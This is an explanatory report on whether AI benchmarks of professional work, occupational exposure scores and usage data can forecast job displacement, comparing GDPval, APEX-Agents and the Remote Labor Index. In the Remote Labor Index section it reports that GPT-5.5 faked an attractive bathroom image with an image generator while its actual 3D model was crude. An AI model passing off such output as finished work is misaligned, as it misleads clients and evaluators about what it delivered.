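# Can AI task benchmarks and usage data warn of economic disruption?

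## What are task-level measures, and why might they give early warning?

Task-level measures track what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or what people use it for, task by task rather than job by job. In some, researchers give a language model the kind of assignment a lawyer or an accountant would get and have professionals grade the result. In others, they estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, or sort chatbot conversations by the kind of work they concern. AI developers publish many of the figures themselves. Economists and officials are interested in these measures because employment statistics record job losses only after they have happened, and a government that means to retrain workers or extend unemployment insurance would like to know sooner.

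Whether task-level measures can give early warning depends first on how tasks relate to jobs, which labour economists were studying well before today's AI.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work. They described it as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked whether a computer could do each one. They defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, and nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write the instructions down. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, which most adults can do without being able to explain how.

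They put the idea into a small model of production:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Output Q comes from routine labour L_R, computers C and nonroutine labour L_N, with β a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together inside the bracket, so either can completely replace the other. Nonroutine labour is outside the bracket, and each hour of it produces more when the total inside is larger. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, which makes nonroutine work more productive, while the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. Workers then move towards nonroutine tasks. Because each worker supplies a fixed amount of labour, the model can describe changes in the work people do but not unemployment.

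Data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction. From the 1970s, American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was strongest in industries that computerised quickly. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60 percent of the relative shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which would not have shown up in a count of job titles. This is probably the best argument for measuring tasks.

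*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) made the picture more general. In its example, making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, and people or machines can do each of these tasks. The model places all tasks on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines can do the tasks up to a cut-off, I, and only people can do those beyond it. Better automation raises I, while new kinds of work for people raise N. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the tasks is N − I. Automation pushes workers out of some tasks, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in the rest. New tasks can also bring workers back in. These effects are compared in a later section.

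In this notation, a test of what AI can do is an attempt to locate I. It gives no information about N, or about whether firms will automate every task up to I. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for simplicity that machines are the cheapest choice in every task they can do, but in practice they often aren't. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, reports that Nissan used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but far less in India, where the same robots were available but wages were about a tenth as high.

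The older way of finding I no longer works. In 2003 an economist could read a description of a task, ask whether it could be reduced to explicit rules, and say with some confidence whether a computer could do it. Today's AI models learn from examples instead of written rules, and machines now drive in city traffic and read handwriting. Since nobody can tell from a description alone whether a model can do a task, researchers have to test it, and to do that across the economy they need a list of tasks.

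### The O*NET list

Nearly everyone uses the task list in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, roughly twenty per occupation, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation. Workers in the job and occupational experts supply the data. The *Task Ratings* file gives importance, relevance and frequency scores for tasks in 911 occupations. A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its average importance is at least 3.0; the rest are supplemental.

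O*NET lists 28 tasks for bank tellers, including counting cash, checking that signatures are genuine, sorting out discrepancies in customers' accounts, ordering money for the branch, answering the telephone, quoting exchange rates and selling savings products. Someone scoring the occupation's exposure to AI would mark which of the 28 tasks a model could do.

Because researchers share the list, they can compare different kinds of results, such as scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a method of scoring them) and a survey of chatbot use that covers the same occupations. But they also share the list's faults. Much of it is old. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations and emerging tasks for 49, so for most occupations the ratings are older than that, and new kinds of work are added late. The frequency scores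 also show how often a task comes up, not how many hours it takes, so a model that can do 20 of a teller's 28 tasks might be able to take over most of the working day or rather little of it.

### When a machine takes a task

Task automation, job change and worker displacement are easily confused. A task is automated when a machine does it in place of a person. A job has changed when its mix of tasks is different but someone still holds it. A worker is displaced when they lose a job, hours or the chance to enter an occupation because a machine does work they would have done. Each of the first two events can happen without the next.

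Bank tellers are the standard example of how a task can be automated without an overall fall in the number of people doing the job. Cash machines took over the most visible part of tellers' work, and by 2010 the United States had about 400,000 of the machines, four times as many as in 1995. Yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to a brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016) that draws on work by the economist James Bessen. Bessen's explanation is that the machines made a branch cheaper to run. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but banks opened more branches, over 40 percent more in urban areas, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

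Not everyone accepts the story. Chace's *The ATM automation meme* reports an analysis by the finance author Erik Sherman that credits most of the growth to a 1994 law letting American banks open branches across state lines. Chace adds that retail bank employment in the United Kingdom stayed at around 350,000 from 1997 to 2013. The British figure is weak evidence about tellers because it covers all retail bank staff, but the timing of the American law is harder to dismiss. On either account, the number of tellers depended on how many branches banks chose to open, which no test of a cash machine could have revealed.

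Teller jobs did later decline, as customers moved to online and mobile banking. The United States had 347,400 tellers in 2024, according to O*NET, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further loss of 44,700 jobs, or 13 percent, between 2025 and 2035. An analyst in 1980 who tested the cash machine, correctly found that it worked, and forecast the decline of the bank teller would have been wrong for thirty years. The forecast would then have looked right, largely because of online and mobile banking, which the analyst had never tested.

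### The early-warning argument

Economists call a measure a leading indicator if it moves before the outcome they want to forecast, and a lagging indicator if it moves after it. Housing permits, for instance, are a leading indicator of home construction because builders apply for them before they start building.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for treating tests of AI as an early signal. It introduces a benchmark, also called GDPval, of professional assignments from 44 occupations, developed by researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They note that existing research on AI's economic impact tracks adoption rates, patterns of use and the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) attributed to AI. But electricity, airplanes and computers took years or even decades to spread through the whole economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had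 to change. Measures that depend on this spread are therefore "lagging indicators of AI impacts". The researchers propose testing the models directly, which makes it possible "to assess economic relevance ahead of widespread adoption".

Firms can use an AI ability only once it exists, and they then take time to adopt it. A good test should therefore detect the ability before it affects figures for AI use, output or employment.

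This establishes an order in time, but a forecast also needs a reasonably steady relation between the size of the early signal and the size of what follows, and some idea of how long the gap will be. If the delay between invention and effect can range from a few years to several decades, as in the history that Patwardhan and colleagues cite, then a high score today is compatible with upheaval next year or in the 2040s. A long delay gives everyone more time to prepare but makes the date harder to predict.

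Some readers have claimed more for the benchmark than the OpenAI researchers do. Their paper offers "economic relevance" and better data on social effects, but it doesn't forecast job losses. In its announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI says it expects AI to change the job market but concedes that most jobs are more than a set of tasks that can be written down. Economists have long been wary of predicting what will happen to jobs from data on tasks. Autor warned in 2013 against confident forecasts about the "future of work" because the understanding of how tasks and jobs fit together was still very modest.

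An indicator leads or lags only in relation to a particular outcome. Patwardhan and colleagues class data on AI use as lagging, which is right if the outcome is a new capability. But the same data may well lead unemployment, because an employer will usually have tried AI on a task before deciding that it needs fewer people.

### From capability to unemployment

This debate uses four kinds of measure, which roughly follow a timeline from capability to use, then hiring, and finally unemployment.

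| Kind of measure | Where it falls on the timeline | What it records | What still has to happen before anyone loses work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Capability | How well a model does sample tasks, often against a professional | Firms must find the model worth using on real work, and then need fewer people |
| Exposure scores | Capability, as estimated from task descriptions | The share of an occupation's tasks that AI could substantially speed up or do | The estimate must be right, and firms must then act on it |
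| Usage indices | Use | Which tasks people bring to AI, and whether they hand them over or work on them together with it | The use must replace labour that someone would have paid for |
| Employment statistics | Hiring, then unemployment | Jobs, vacancies, hours, wages and people out of work | Nothing, though the cause may be something other than AI |

Exposure scores can be published before any benchmark for the same occupation exists, because they require no working model, only a description of each task and a judgment about what the technology can do or soon will. They can therefore provide earlier evidence than benchmarks, but that evidence is weaker.

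Hiring comes before unemployment in the sequence because an employer who needs fewer people can start by leaving vacancies empty, which is cheaper and less painful than dismissing staff. The first people affected may be those looking for their first job in an occupation. They won't be counted in layoffs, and if they find other work they won't be counted as unemployed either, so displacement here includes lost entry to an occupation as well as lost jobs. This order can vary, however. A company that expects AI to improve quickly might stop recruiting before it uses the technology, in which case hiring would change before the usage data did.

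Measures lower in the table are closer to the harm but leave less time to act. A benchmark score may come years before any harm, but it doesn't show how employers will respond. An unemployment figure measures harm to workers fairly directly, but only after they have lost their jobs, and analysts may still disagree about whether AI was the cause.

### Warnings that oblige someone to act

In one area of AI policy, developers already act on capability tests without waiting for harm. A frontier risk framework is a developer's published policy for testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of the day.) The policy's main component is the capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

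Biology gives the clearest example. A developer might set its threshold at the point where a model could give someone with only basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Before release, specialists test how much the model adds to what such a person could do without it. If the results reach the threshold, or come so close that the developer cannot rule it out, the developer must add protections before releasing the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. The test result triggers this obligation even if no attack has occurred, though in most cases the developer wrote the rule itself and can change it.

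The early-warning argument for jobs is similar, since the idea is also to test the model and learn something before the harm arrives. The difference is that a high score on a benchmark of professional work doesn't oblige anyone to act.

The first question is whether task-level measures forecast displacement accurately and early enough to be useful. Several years of employment data since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 can now help answer it. The second is whether a good forecast of job loss, if one existed, should bind an AI developer as a biological test result does, or whether governments and employers have the duty to respond. Even if the measures proved reliable, the second question would remain open, because a forecast could be as much a reason for a legislature to act as for a developer to hold back a model. If they proved unreliable, that would be a strong argument against any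 threshold based on them, but job loss would be just as serious a harm.

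## How do benchmarks of professional work compare AI with people?

Three benchmarks test AI models on the kind of work that people do for pay. In February 2026, the best models scored 74 percent on GDPval, 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only one of these scores might have concluded that AI had caught up with office workers, or that it was still far behind them. Much of the gap comes from the researchers' choices about which work to test and how to judge it.

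### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their economic importance rather than by what models find hard. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP, and from each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those that people do mainly on a computer. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label O*NET tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

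The $3 trillion is the pay for whole jobs, but up to 40 percent of a qualifying occupation's tasks, by weight, can be done away from a computer, and GDPval doesn't test those. The benchmark therefore covers well under $3 trillion of work.

The researchers then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. The research organisation Epoch AI's review of the three benchmarks, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), describes several of these tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote in Excel that must meet World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one on an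 insurance claim.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. They take an expert about 7 hours on average, but half take 4 hours or less and the longest takes 605 hours. The launch scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. With so few tasks for each, the overall score is more reliable than the scores for individual occupations.

### What a win-or-tie rate means

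An expert from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled results, one of which is a professional's work. Each comparison takes over an hour. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert judges the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons with professionals. This is a little further from equality than it seems, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals did the same tasks and a share t of the comparisons ended in ties, each would have a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2, which is more than half.

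By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had surpassed the launch result, reaching 74 percent (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties), according to Brand and Burnham's review. With that many ties, a model equal to the professionals would score 57 percent. Graders preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's.

Two experts judging the same GDPval comparison agree 71 percent of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23 percent of the new ratings favoured the model. Random disagreement matters less in the overall score because the researchers collected nine verdicts per task, or nearly 2,000 for each model.

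However, more verdicts won't remove a preference that graders share. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* points out that models did much better on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs than on plain text, and suggests that neat layout was swaying the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, which could explain some of the difference. But another of their experiments supports the suspicion, because GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when they gave it a long instruction to check its work, mostly for formatting faults. Good formatting is part of professional work, so graders aren't wrong to reward it, but a higher score may not reflect better legal or financial reasoning.

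The grading wasn't fully blind either. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style, and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to imitate it. This automated grader agrees with the experts 66 percent of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. That figure is an average over the models OpenAI had at the time, so it doesn't show whether the grader would stay accurate as models improved. A later experiment with another AI judge, on the Remote Labor Index, suggests it might not.

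Results from late 2026 are hard to compare with the original series. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks. According to Brand and Burnham, this version uses an AI judge to compare models with one another and includes no human work, so it ranks models but doesn't measure how any of them compares with a professional. In September the company found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns (rounds of action by the model) per GDPval task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference more relevant to cost than to quality.

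OpenAI has built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article doesn't give the score itself, which would not be comparable with the 47.6 and 74 percent anyway because the tasks are different.

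### From win rate to hours saved

A win-or-tie rate doesn't tell an employer how much time the model would save, because somebody has to check the model's work and redo it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving for a simple routine in which an expert gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. The expected time is

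T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the expert would need to do the task unaided.

Suppose a task takes an expert 7 hours, reviewing the model's output takes one hour, and the expert accepts 47.5 percent of outputs, about the rate Claude Opus 4.1 achieved at launch. The model's own working time, M, is only minutes and can be ignored. The expert redoes the other 52.5 percent of tasks, so the expected time per task is 1 + 0.525 × 7 = 4.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast as working without the model.

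On the public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent. Letting it try once, then having the expert review the result and redo it if necessary, made the expert 1.12 times as fast and cut the cost by a factor of 1.18. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 percent, would have slowed the expert down. If review and rework were left out, GPT-5 would have appeared 90 times faster than a person and 474 times cheaper.

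Review time therefore greatly affects the result. With these averages, trying the model saves time only if its work is good enough more than about 28 percent of the time. Even a model that never failed would make an expert who still reviewed everything at most 3.7 times as fast (404 divided by 109). At GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent, the same times give a speed-up of about 1.9. To go much faster, firms would have to review faster or check only part of the work.

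The formula also applies a single average acceptance rate to all tasks, although models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In an invented example, an expert has a 2-hour task that the model gets right 65 percent of the time and a 12-hour task that it gets right 30 percent of the time. The averages are still 7 hours and 47.5 percent. But the model now fails more often on the task that takes the expert longer, so with an hour's review for each task the speed-up drops from 1.5 to about 1.3.

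The estimated speed-up also depends on what counts as good enough. The estimate assumes that the expert must redo the task from scratch whenever GPT-5's work loses to the professional's. When other experts re-rated those losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. An employer who accepted everything else could use more than 80 percent of GPT-5's results, and the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2 instead of 1.12. That standard might be sensible for a routine internal memo, but probably not for a court filing.

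Patwardhan and colleagues mention further omissions, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. They don't count the time supervisors spend reviewing human work, which makes the model look worse than it should. They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Such mistakes made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's losses, or just under 2 percent of all its results, and a single one could wipe out the savings from many successful tasks.

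An expert can also ask the model to try again. On the paper's figures, retrying until the work is good enough raises GPT-5's speed-up to 1.39. But this calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success. A person who corrects the instructions after each failure might do better, but if the model can't do the task, each retry wastes another 109 minutes of review.

### APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

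APEX-Agents, built by the AI data company Mercor, is narrower. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which take people about 2 hours on average. According to Brand and Burnham, the model works in a simulated office with many files and applications, most of them irrelevant to the task. For instance, it might have to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, while the folders also contain documents about an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws.

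GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, so APEX-Agents adds a realistic difficulty. But in APEX-Agents, an AI judge checks the model's answer against a list of facts it should contain, not against a person's answer. A score of 30 percent therefore doesn't directly measure how often the model matches a banker or a lawyer, who might also miss items on the list. Mercor also used AI models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

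The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they hired 358 freelancers, most of whose work came through the platform Upwork, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected, then added some from other sources, which brought the total to 240. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered.

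The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements, web games and data analysis. Freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and charged an average of $633. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority finds the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

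Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval, but most of the difference probably comes from the high failure rate. When the index launched, no AI agent (a model that can use software and work through a job in steps) completed more than 2.5 percent of the projects. Two evaluators who each failed 97 percent of submissions at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can judge borderline work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

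At launch, though, most failures were clear-cut. Evaluators found 45.6 percent of the submissions poor in quality, 35.7 percent incomplete and 17.6 percent corrupted or in an unusable format. Some had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

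### Why the scores were so far apart

In February 2026 the three benchmarks compared as follows, according to Brand and Burnham.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly with visual output |
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Real projects from the past |
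| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Judge | Human experts, comparing with a professional's work | AI model, using a list of required facts | Human evaluators, comparing with a professional's work |
| Top score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Brand and Burnham say AI scores low on the Remote Labor Index mainly because its projects take people much longer than the other benchmarks' tasks and require images, video, sound and 3D models, which AI handles less well than text. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval, so task length can't fully explain the ranking. The cluttered folders and deliberately difficult questions in APEX-Agents are more likely reasons for its lower scores.

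The agents' equipment also affected their results. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. They worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or some of the other design programs freelancers use. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates what models can do, because it makes them manage 79 separate tools, many of which duplicate software they could have used directly.

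Newer benchmarks show how much a score depends on the work tested. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12 percent in early November 2026. They argue that OpenAI was wrong to select work by its share of GDP, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the strongest models earn back their cost. Three weeks later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

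This argument makes sense for an investor who wants to know where AI will make money, but it is less persuasive for a government worried about jobs. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, where many people do office work, and a model could transform clerical employment without getting any better at designing chips. Neither GDPx's 12 percent nor GDPval's 74 percent measures how much human work AI can do. When models approach the top of one benchmark, researchers write a harder one and scores start again near the bottom, so the trend on a fixed set of tasks is more informative than the score on any one date.

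### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three new models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent of the projects to a professional standard, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent. Fable 5's result was more than six times the best result at the benchmark's launch less than a year before. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists Fable 5 first with 15.8 percent. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the July figure probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

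The Center had first announced a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6 percent.

A better setup accounts for part of the rise. By July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Scale Labs gives a limit of $30 for the earlier tests. The July results therefore don't show how much of the improvement since launch came from the models alone. But all three new models had the same kind of setup, and Fable 5 still did about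 twice as well as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the models themselves have improved.

Even when AI can complete a project, it may not do so cheaply. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, including the failures, compared with the $633 the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was lower, since the Center chose budgets that most projects wouldn't exhaust. Still, a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures too, and pay someone to identify them.

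The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It built an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3 percent. They then had it grade two models it had never seen.

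| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 times |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and today's agents are bad at using 3D software.

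This is a particular problem for early warning because a judge that was accurate on last year's models could greatly overstate a new model's improvement, causing a false alarm just as the model comes out. A dashboard of potential wage losses already builds on the Remote Labor Index, so a grading error of this size would also distort its dollar estimates. APEX-Agents may be less affected, because checking an answer against a list of facts is easier than judging an animation, but its scores would be more convincing if human experts regularly checked a sample.

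### Do longer tasks defeat AI?

One popular way to forecast AI progress measures ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the method well known, mainly with software tasks. Researchers collect tasks of many lengths, record how long skilled people take, and fit a curve such as

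p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. We could estimate when models will manage a day's work, then a month's, if we assume that h keeps doubling at a steady rate.

The method works only if longer tasks are harder for the model (β > 0). This holds on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. If the curve is flat, h is undefined, because a model that succeeds on about 16 percent of projects whatever their length has no length at which it succeeds half the time.

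How long a task takes a person doesn't always show whether a model can do it. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a video game can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, while digital art or coding that would take a person many hours takes a model minutes. Human completion times partly reflect how slowly people draw or type, a limit models don't share.

AI models did not do noticeably better on the shorter projects in the Remote Labor Index, which weakens Brand and Burnham's suggestion that long completion times helped to keep scores low. Their other explanation, that AI is weak at working with images, sound and 3D models, fits the July results better.

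The finding is based on rather few successes. Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15, so there can't have been many in each group once the researchers had sorted them by length. The Center also says the pattern may change as models improve. For now, a time horizon from software tasks may be a fair guide to programming, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting when AI will take over a designer's or an animator's week-long projects.

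### What all three benchmarks leave out

In all three benchmarks, the model gets one written request and returns one finished result. At work, a large part of the job can be finding out what the client or manager wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how models handle missing context by cutting GDPval requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that, in the original results, models did less well in many occupations where people have to infer what a client leaves unsaid.

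The lack of conversation can also lower the model's score. A freelancer would normally show a client a draft and revise it, and some of the AI work that evaluators rejected might have passed after a round of comments. The estimate of time saved, by contrast, favors the model because it leaves out the time someone needs to write a request detailed enough for the model to follow.

None of the benchmarks involves working with colleagues either. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team. Mazeika et al. acknowledge that even an AI that completed every project in their index might do worse than people at the kinds of work it excludes.

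Many companies also rely on their own software and confidential records, but GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary tools or personal information. The files in APEX-Agents are messy, but Mercor supplied them, and Brand and Burnham can't say how closely they resemble a real company's. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can take account of an employer's policies, procedures or strategy. These gaps may not protect jobs, because an employer could reorganise the work so that the model gets tidy requests and a person handles the rest.

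When a model makes a mistake on a benchmark, nobody loses money or gets sued. At work, the accountant who signs the accounts is responsible for them, whoever or whatever prepared them, and so has good reason to keep checking. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend a larger share of their time on such checking as models improve. On GDPval's figures, an employer who stopped checking would save far more time than one who switched to a better model, but would also let through the occasional catastrophic error. Benchmark scores can't predict how many employers will take that risk.

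## How are occupations scored for exposure to AI, and how did earlier scores fare?

Benchmarks cover a few dozen occupations at most, while exposure scores can cover the whole labour market. Economists produced such scores years before ChatGPT, so there is now enough employment data to check the older ones.

### Scoring a task

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, devised the best-known score for exposure to language models. They gave each task one of three labels. A task is directly exposed (E1) if a person using ChatGPT or a similar tool could do it in half the time or less, at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. A task is E2 if the model alone wouldn't save that much time but software built around it could. All other tasks are unexposed (E0).

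The main score for an occupation, β, is

β = (share of tasks labelled E1) + 0.5 × (share labelled E2)

Tasks that need software count half because somebody must first invest in building it. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four are directly exposed, four need software and two are unexposed, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI could do 60 percent of the job. If each task takes a tenth of the working week and the model exactly halves the time for the four directly exposed tasks, the worker saves 20 percent of the week. If added software halved the time for the four tasks that need it, the saving would rise to 40 percent. The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues usually count O*NET's core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. If the two unexposed tasks were core and the other eight supplemental,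 the score would fall from 0.6 to 6/12, or 0.5.

They also report a narrow measure, α, which ignores the tasks that need software, and a broad one, ζ, which counts them in full.

| Measure | Weight on tasks that need software | Ten-task example | Average occupation, human raters | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 3% |
| β | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 19% |
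| ζ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 49% |

The share of heavily exposed workers ranges from 3 to 49 percent, depending on how one counts software that mostly didn't exist in 2023.

### Who rates the tasks

People and GPT-4 both rated exposure. The people worked mainly from a list of about 2,000 general work activities that O*NET links to its tasks. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly need strength or dexterity, and hired annotators labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks. The annotators knew the technology from reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, but they didn't come from a wide range of occupations. They also mostly couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to, even though the same activity can involve different work in different occupations. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online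 merchant emailing a confirmation. GPT-4 rated every task and was given the occupation each time.

People and GPT-4 gave a task the same label, out of three, 65.6 percent of the time. They agreed 80.8 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but chance alone would produce about 75 percent agreement, because each marked about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22. Agreement was much further above chance on whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software. They agreed on 82.1 percent of those answers, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65.

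The raters broadly agreed on which tasks AI might eventually speed up, but hardly agreed on which ones it could speed up already, which matters more for early warning. Slightly changing GPT-4's instructions also changed about a quarter of its labels.

Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of these errors, and Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the human raters agreed closely on occupations' overall scores. But they still differed widely at the top of the range. On the broad measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters rated only 15 that way.

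### Do different scores rank occupations alike?

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) describes two of the main alternatives, which use different evidence. Michael Webb measures how much the text of patents overlaps with descriptions of occupations. Edward Felten and co-authors link applications of AI, such as image recognition, to human abilities, and then link those abilities to the occupations that need them. Across these studies, well-paid occupations that require higher education score as the most exposed.

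The scores differ more in detail. Eloundou and colleagues used a set of earlier scores plus wages to predict their own, and accounted for 61 to 73 percent of the variation. Webb's AI score had a small positive relationship with theirs. Felten's had almost none once they held the other measures constant, though this doesn't rule out a simple correlation between the two.

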